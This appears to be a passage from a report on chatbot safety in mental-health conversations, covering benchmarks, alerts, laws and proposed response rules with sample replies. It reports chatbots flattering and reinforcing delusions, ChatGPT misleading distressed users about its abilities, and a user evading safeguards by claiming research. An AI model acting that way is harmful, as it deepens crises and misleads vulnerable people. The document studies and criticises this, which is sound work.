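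DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 invented conversations in 19 languages, with teenagers, adults and carers among the users. The experts, from 22 countries, wrote 5,262 criteria for judging the replies, about four per conversation. The criteria carry different weights. If asking whether a user is safe counted for five points and using plain language counted for one, a plainly worded reply that never asked about safety would score one out of six.

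This method should show what a reply left out better than a single pass-or-fail grade does. For example, it could reward a model for inviting the user to keep talking, which OLMo seldom did, according to the therapists who rated it. But developers can train models on a public test, and invented users may be easier to answer than real ones.

Other recent tests had mixed results. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that chatbots' replies to obvious crises had improved greatly, but that they still had trouble with fiction and role-play about suicide. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help.

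### Warnings, breaks and alerts

Some safeguards work outside the reply. A user might hint at suicide on Monday, then ask a question on Thursday that looks ordinary but is dangerous in light of Monday's conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

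In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company again left out the underlying rates. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous in a later conversation.

The summaries do not cover delusions, although delusions often develop over many conversations. OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not psychosis. *AI and Suicide Prevention* warns that a chatbot's ordinary memory can carry a delusion from one conversation to the next. In May, ChatGPT's memory might therefore include the claim that Ruth is a prophet but no note that she had stopped sleeping in April.

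ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI redirects some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. Users disliked being moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 this way, according to *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. The reminders are easy to dismiss, and OpenAI has published no evidence that they shorten sessions or prevent harm.

Other measures involve another person. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive safety notifications. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if they might need support. This could restore some of the outside attention that a private chat removes. *AI and Suicide Prevention* notes that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear a forced hospital stay. They might say even less to a chatbot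 that could alert someone without their agreement, so it also matters that users choose the contact in advance. The review identified no company that reported users' self-harm to the police or connected them directly to a human helper.

The alerts to parents have already failed in outside tests, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, and Chakarian, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Spec in December 2025 and announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. In October the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, called the product an "unacceptable risk". Harrison Dupré quotes the nonprofit's Robbie Torney, who said that parents would expect the product to warn them of trouble, avoid acting like a friend and teach instead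 of doing homework, but that it behaved much like the previous version on all three.

Tests like these can show that an alert did not arrive, but not how often alerts fail in real families. Even occasional failures are serious, because a parent who expects an alert may take silence to mean that all is well.

### State and national laws

California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions were in force by January 2026. Both apply to chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship. California's definition may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. New York's is narrower because the chatbot must also remember earlier conversations and ask emotional questions without prompting.

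| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | The operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish the protocol | The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to crisis services |
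| Regular reminders | Every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors: take a break, and this is not a human | At the start and every three hours, for everyone: this is not a human |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Delusions and identity beliefs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both laws require chatbots to refer people to help, but a chatbot could comply by showing a phone number and saying nothing else useful. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Those figures will not show whether anyone called, or how many people in danger the chatbot missed.

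In 2026, Washington State passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. The draft required a person to take over the conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide. It also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering delusions, though it does not mention them. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. It is doubtful whether the ban covers a chatbot that strengthens a delusion by agreeing with it, because the agreement may be an unintended result of training. Since August 2026 the Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.

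Notices of this kind would do little for someone like Ruth. She believes her message comes from a mind inside a machine, so a reminder that the chatbot is a machine would not contradict her. Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT, long enough for as many as 100 of the reminders New York requires every three hours, but he never thought he was talking to a human.

### Beliefs that the chatbot introduces

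The companies' rules mostly cover how a model should respond to beliefs the user already has, and give little guidance on ideas the model might introduce. Suppose a woman says she loses hours of the day, and a chatbot suggests that she may be several people. She has not expressed an ungrounded belief, so a rule against affirming such beliefs would not apply. The 2025 Spec told models not to provide diagnoses, which would rule out telling her that she has dissociative identity disorder. But that rule does not cover labels such as "plural" or "prophet", which are not diagnoses.

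The rules are also unclear about people who are content with a rare identity. A plural person who asks for help with a shared diary isn't distressed, and a model has no agreed way to decide whether her belief about herself is "ungrounded". One model might go along with the belief and another might suggest a doctor, and either response could arguably follow the Spec.

The rules also don't address how beliefs spread across users. They cover a reply's effect on one user, so a model could comply in every conversation while offering the same unusual identity to thousands of people with different, vague troubles. Only the company could see that pattern, and neither the state laws nor the published policies appear to require it to look for it.

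## How a model should respond

A chatbot often has to answer without knowing whether a user is ill, devout or writing a novel, and it cannot examine her or contact her family. Seven rules would cover most of these conversations. No published trial appears to have tested them on people who were developing a delusion while using a chatbot, so they rest on related research and clinical judgment.

| Rule | What supports it |
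|---|---|
| Acknowledge the feeling without confirming the belief | Clinical judgment, one small randomised experiment with volunteers, and tests on simulated users |
| Add no new content, names or significance to the belief | Analogy with experiments on everyday beliefs, plus chat logs and case histories |
| Offer ordinary explanations, as possibilities | Clinical judgment |
| Ask about sleep, distress, safety and other people | Research on asking about suicide, and clinical judgment for the rest |
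| Give no detail about methods of suicide or self-harm | Analogy with population studies of news coverage |
| Show that crises pass | Analogy with randomised trials of recovery stories, which had small effects |
| Judge the whole conversation, not only the last message | Tests of chatbots |

The rule about methods has the strongest support, because suicides by a particular method rise after the news describes that method. The rule about ordinary explanations has the weakest support, and clinicians disagree about it.

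### Talking with someone who has a delusion

Many psychiatrists learned to avoid discussing a patient's delusion, for fear of strengthening it, and to explain early on that it was a symptom of illness. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* (Lüllmann and Lincoln, 2013) compared this approach with a more sympathetic one. The analysis covered 79 healthy students, who each imagined being convinced that someone was following them and tracing their phone calls. Each student then met a "clinician" in a white coat. She told a randomly chosen half that the belief was not real and came from a mental illness, and told the rest that their fear was understandable and that many people have similar thoughts.

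Students who met the sympathetic clinician were more willing to accept treatment from her and to have psychological therapy. Willingness to take medication did not differ. But seven students commented that the sympathetic clinician seemed to confirm their paranoid thoughts, which is the danger with an agreeable chatbot. Healthy students who imagine a delusion may react differently from people who have one. The sympathetic clinician also mentioned that she sometimes felt watched herself, which a chatbot can't honestly say, though it can say that many people feel watched.

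Contradicting a delusion is risky. Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, analysed recordings of first meetings between five psychiatrists and 14 patients at a hospital in Rome. In 127 of 296 passages about delusions, the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed. The psychiatrist challenged the belief in 76 and suggested another explanation in 41. Both responses sometimes made patients defend their beliefs. One patient, asked whether there was any chance of being wrong, said there was none. Another, asked whether the belief ever weakened, agreed that it was stronger under stress and faded with relaxation. The study did not follow the patients to see which approach helped.

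Advice for the public is similar. Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019) tells people neither to pretend to agree with a delusion nor to reason or argue about it. They should acknowledge that the experience is real to the person, and can add that "it's not like that for me". *Psychosis First Aid Guidelines for Asian Countries* also advises against arguing. The international advice, like the #chatsafe guidelines, was developed using the Delphi method, so it rests on expert opinion. *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* (Cottrill, Bond and colleagues, 2021) reports that each statement needed the support of at least 80% of the professionals and 80% of the patients and carers.

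Simulated conversations suggest that accepting a user's delusion does more damage than comforting them. *Lost in Delusion* simulated conversations in pairs, one with a deluded user and one with the same user equally distressed but not deluded. Models that kept accepting the user's premises were less likely to direct the deluded user to help (a correlation of −0.44), but slightly more likely to direct the non-deluded user to it (+0.26). Models that offered more comfort also suggested help less often, but this link was equally strong in both versions. A model that comforts a deluded user should therefore also avoid accepting the delusion and direct them to help.

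The advice not to reason with people suits a bystander whose friend is completely convinced. It would not have helped Allan Brooks, who asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real. When a user asks a direct question, the model should answer it plainly and give reasons. If she rejects the answer, the model can say once that it sees things differently, then turn to how she is coping.

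### Adding nothing to the belief

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), Reese, Haimes and colleagues sent four models messages based on descriptions of real patients. In one, the user said he could grant wishes and that green shadows were plotting to kill him. A Llama model advised him to put up a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", though he had not mentioned barriers. A chatbot can shape a belief by adding ideas like this, and someone who follows such advice may shut himself in.

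Even good advice can add to a delusion, as some of Gemini's did for Lee, the invented user who thought he lived in a simulation. Nicholls and colleagues cite the psychologist Brendan Maher, who argued that deluded people often reason soundly from a strange premise. If so, when a model responds as if the premise were true, there is little reason to expect the user to reject what follows from it.

A model should not be the first to suggest that a user is a prophet or several people. If a user has already described an experience in full and asks whether there is a word for it, the model should answer, since learning that others share a wish can bring great relief. It should offer the word as one possibility among others.

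Ordinary explanations work best when stated as general facts. "Several nights without sleep can make coincidences feel meaningful" is easier to accept than "You are imagining this because you are tired". The review *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* gives the example of telling a patient that the stress of a divorce can cause breathing difficulties. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* also recommends that chatbots offer alternative explanations. But Reese and colleagues mark a reply as unsafe if it questions the delusion at all. Patients in Rome sometimes became defensive, so offering one explanation once is probably enough.

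### What to ask

Reese and colleagues also count it as a failure if a model asks more about the belief or its consequences, encourages the user to keep talking, or gives any advice except to see a professional. They worry that explaining a delusion will strengthen it. But the psychiatrists in Rome often asked such questions, and the first-aid guidelines recommend listening to people who want to talk about their delusions.

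What a model asks about probably matters more than whether it asks a question. Asking "What does the message say?" invites more prophecy, and a chatbot is likely to join in. The model can avoid this by asking "When did you last sleep properly?", and the answer is useful whether or not the user is ill. Therapists interviewed for *It's not a life of war and conflict* described listening to psychotic patients' delusions while helping them with practical matters such as sleep routines. A model can also ask who else knows about the belief and what they think. It should ask directly about suicide at any hint of it, because research has found no sign that asking plants the idea.

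### Reading the whole conversation

A model's responses can get worse or better as a conversation grows, depending on how it uses the earlier messages. In *Lost in Delusion*, when a model had to summarise the conversation before each reply, its odds of directing the user to help fell by 39%. The summaries may have repeated the delusion until it seemed like an agreed fact. When the model instead had to judge whether the user was deluded and then write itself advice on how to respond, those odds rose and it confirmed fewer delusions.

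A model should look through earlier messages for signs of how the user is doing, such as how much she has slept, what she has spent and whom she has stopped seeing. It may also find its own mistakes there. Claude Opus 4.5 apologised to Lee for its part in the story, while GPT-5.2 sometimes redescribed the story as a metaphor, which Nicholls and colleagues thought could feel like gaslighting. An apology is also more honest, although nobody has tested which response a deluded person would accept more readily.

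### Most alarms would be false

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Among a million users, a hypothetical detector that caught 95% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 665 people who show these signs and 9,993 who don't, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

Catching every affected user would raise that 6% only to 6.5%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 40%, but some current models are far less accurate than that. In *Lost in Delusion*, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly classified users as deluded for 62% of messages from people who were only distressed, and OLMo 3 7B missed 80% of the delusional messages.

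Suicide prevention has the same difficulty. *AI and Suicide Prevention* quotes Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

Further evidence makes the detector more likely to be right. If one in ten users who reported both sleepless nights and a secret mission were affected, it would be correct about 91% of the time in that group. It would probably make more mistakes than this, though, because well and ill users in that group would write similar things.

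A reply should therefore do no harm if the suspicion is mistaken. If the user is just a tired novelist, a question about sleep takes a few seconds to answer. Telling every flagged user that they are psychotic would insult or frighten 15 well people for each person who is. The experiment with students suggests that even that person might then be less willing to accept help.

### Risk of harm, not strangeness

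The first-aid guidelines are meant only for people whose experiences affect them badly, and they note that hearing the voices of dead relatives is normal in some Aboriginal communities. If a user is certain that he was a monk in a past life, but sleeps well and wants a soup recipe, the model should give him the recipe. The model should ask about sleep if a user has been awake for three nights and plans to remortgage the house in the morning, even if his only belief is the ordinary one that his café will succeed.

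If there is no sign of harm, the model should help. If the user is losing sleep, money or friends, it should ask about that, suggest someone to talk to, and encourage her to postpone anything she can't undo. If someone's life may be in danger, it should urge the user to get emergency help and refuse anything that would add to the danger, but keep talking to her. Some situations are urgent even when the person seems calm. The panels in Cottrill and colleagues' study agreed that a new mother with delusions about her baby needs a crisis team immediately.

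A model must also be honest about what it cannot do. According to Adler, ChatGPT misled Brooks about its abilities, and it also misled another man in distress, who believed it was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. A chatbot that cannot alert anyone should say so, because a user who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it.

### A user with a mission and no sleep

In April, Ruth writes to the chatbot that she has slept five hours since Sunday. She says she now knows why she was chosen and must drive to the capital tonight to deliver the message. She adds that the chatbot has surely known this all along.

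One poor reply would be, "Messengers have always travelled by night. Let's plan your route." The model would be accepting Ruth's mission, making it grander and helping her set out by car. Another would be, "You are experiencing a psychotic episode. These beliefs are delusions. Please consult a psychiatrist." This may be correct, but the model can't know that, and Ruth would probably close the chat.

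A better reply would be: "Five hours of sleep since Sunday is very little, and it sounds as if you feel you have to do this alone. I haven't known anything about you all along. I'm a computer program and I have no message for you. If I suggested otherwise earlier, I was wrong, and I'm sorry. Going without sleep can make things feel urgent and full of meaning. Please don't drive tonight. Who could come and be with you? Have you had any thoughts of hurting yourself or anyone else?"

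The reply acknowledges Ruth's exhaustion and isolation without agreeing that anyone chose her. It also addresses what she implied about the chatbot, since the model can answer that. The advice not to drive is sound even if Ruth is well, because nobody should drive across the country after so little sleep. The reply is also short. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's replies were safe but long and full of lists, which could make them read like a manual.

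If Ruth says the message tells her to hurt someone, or that she is leaving anyway, the model should urge her to call emergency services or have someone call for her. If she says she is frightened and her sister lives nearby, the model could help her text her sister to ask her to come over.

### A user who is several people and content

A user writes that there are four of them in one body, and that they have lived this way since their teens and get on well. They want a shared calendar so that whoever is in charge on Thursday knows what another of them promised on Monday.

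A poor reply would express concern, mention dissociative identity disorder and ask about childhood trauma. It would turn a request for a calendar into a medical assessment, though the user has described no distress. An enthusiastic reply that suggested there may be others who haven't spoken yet, and offered to help find them, could be worse, because therapists who looked for more personalities in the 1980s tended to find them.

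A better reply would be, "You could have one column for the promise, one for who made it and one for anything the next person needs to know. Would you like it by day or by week?"

The first-aid guidelines recommend using people's own words for their experiences. A model can do this without accepting any theory of what a person is, just as it can help plan a baptism without accepting a theology. If the user asks whether they are really four people, the model can say that it doesn't have a way to settle this, that people disagree about what makes someone one person or several, and that the user's experience may be sincere either way.

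If the user later mentions finding themselves across town with no memory of the journey, the model should ask whether they are safe and suggest seeing a doctor, as it would for anyone else with a memory gap. Alcohol, some medicines and seizures can also cause lost time.

### A user who wants a healthy leg removed

A man writes that his left leg has never felt like part of him. He has wanted a surgeon to remove it since he was seven, has told nobody, and asks whether he is mad.

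"I can't discuss self-harm" would be a poor reply because it would punish him for finally telling someone. "Your true self has one leg, and you deserve to be whole" would also be a poor reply, because it would treat the feeling and wish he described as his destiny.

A better reply would be: "That's a long time to keep something to yourself. Wanting this doesn't by itself mean you've lost touch with reality. Other people have described the same feeling, often starting in childhood, and researchers don't yet know what causes it. How much is it troubling you now? Have you ever hurt the leg, or come close to it? I won't help with anything that could injure you, but I can help you work out how to tell a doctor or therapist."

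He has already described the wish in full, so telling him that others share it adds little to it and may relieve his shame. The question about injury matters because most of the amputees Michael First interviewed had risked their lives to lose the limb. If he asks about the ethics of surgery, the model can discuss the arguments on both sides, but it should not direct him to forums where members exchange dangerous advice.

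If he said instead that the leg had begun to feel foreign that morning, the model should tell him to get urgent medical help, because a stroke can cause this feeling.

### A reply to suicidal thoughts

A user writes that she can't see the point of going on and that her family would be better off without her. A good reply might be:

"I'm so sorry it's this painful. Feeling like a burden doesn't mean you are one. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, please call or text 988 (US) or call 116 123 (UK) now, and put some distance between yourself and anything you could use to hurt yourself. Feelings this strong often ease, even when that seems impossible. Who could be with you tonight? I can help you work out what to say to them."

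The model asks her directly about suicide, gives her one number to call and mentions no method. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, skilled clinicians acknowledge patients' pain and gently question their belief that they are a burden. An agreeable chatbot might only acknowledge the pain.

For *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who works in suicide prevention and has had suicidal thoughts herself. She thinks a chatbot should first judge how urgent the danger is. For someone in an acute crisis, she suggests "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes", because people in this state do not realise they are unlikely to feel this way as strongly in a few days, or even a few hours.

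A model should word that hope carefully. Mental Health First Aid International lists "I'm sure it will pass" among phrases that trivialise distress, though the Argentine and Chilean panels in *Development of mental health first-aid guidelines for psychosis* chose to leave out that warning. "Feelings this strong often ease" is a weaker claim and easier to believe. Whiteside also recommends true stories from people who survived. A model should save these until the user is out of immediate danger, and it must never make them up.

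### Autonomy, stigma and refusal

Adults are entitled to odd beliefs and bad decisions, and a model that redirects them can be paternalistic. Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation. GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted one saying that his thoughts had become frightening and he needed support. This was kind, and perhaps what he needed, but it wasn't what he had asked for. Changing the letter without telling him would have been wrong, but this was acceptable because GPT-5.2 was open about what it was doing and he could still write his own.

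A cautious model can also insult people. Nielsen and Osler warn that talk of "AI psychosis" may lead people to treat ordinary beliefs as illness. A model should not ask a woman about her sleep just because she says God has called her to the priesthood. It should ask only if it would ask an atheist who was equally tired and about to do something equally drastic. A transgender user should get the name and pronouns he asks for, and help with whatever he came for. Under the rule against adding an identity, the model also should not suggest another explanation for who he is unless he asks for one.

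A chatbot should refuse a dangerous request but continue the conversation. Some developers may prefer a model that refuses to discuss these subjects at all, since a refusal is predictable and cannot validate a delusion, but this leaves the user alone when she has asked for company. *AI and Suicide Prevention* cites research in which a "warm handoff", where one professional personally introduces a patient to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A chatbot can't make that introduction, but it can help someone decide whom to call and what to say.

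A model shouldn't diagnose, but it needs to recognise signs of illness in order to reply well. It can do this without a diagnosis, just as a friend can see that Ruth is in trouble without knowing whether she has bipolar disorder. If she asks whether she is psychotic, the model should say that it can't tell from a chat, explain why her lack of sleep is worrying, and suggest seeing a doctor, who can also look for physical causes.

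Finally, the user may be writing fiction. Nicholls and colleagues found that Grok sometimes assumed Lee was role-playing and never checked. Asking "Is this for a story, or is it happening to you?" would usually be enough. A novelist can answer easily and get help with the story. The model should ask again if the user switches from "she" to "I" or gives a real departure time for the character's journey. The rule about methods applies to fiction as well. A scene about a suicide can be truthful and moving without details that a reader could copy. *AI and Suicide Prevention* describes a writer who was actively suicidal and got around a chatbot's safeguards by saying that his questions were for research.
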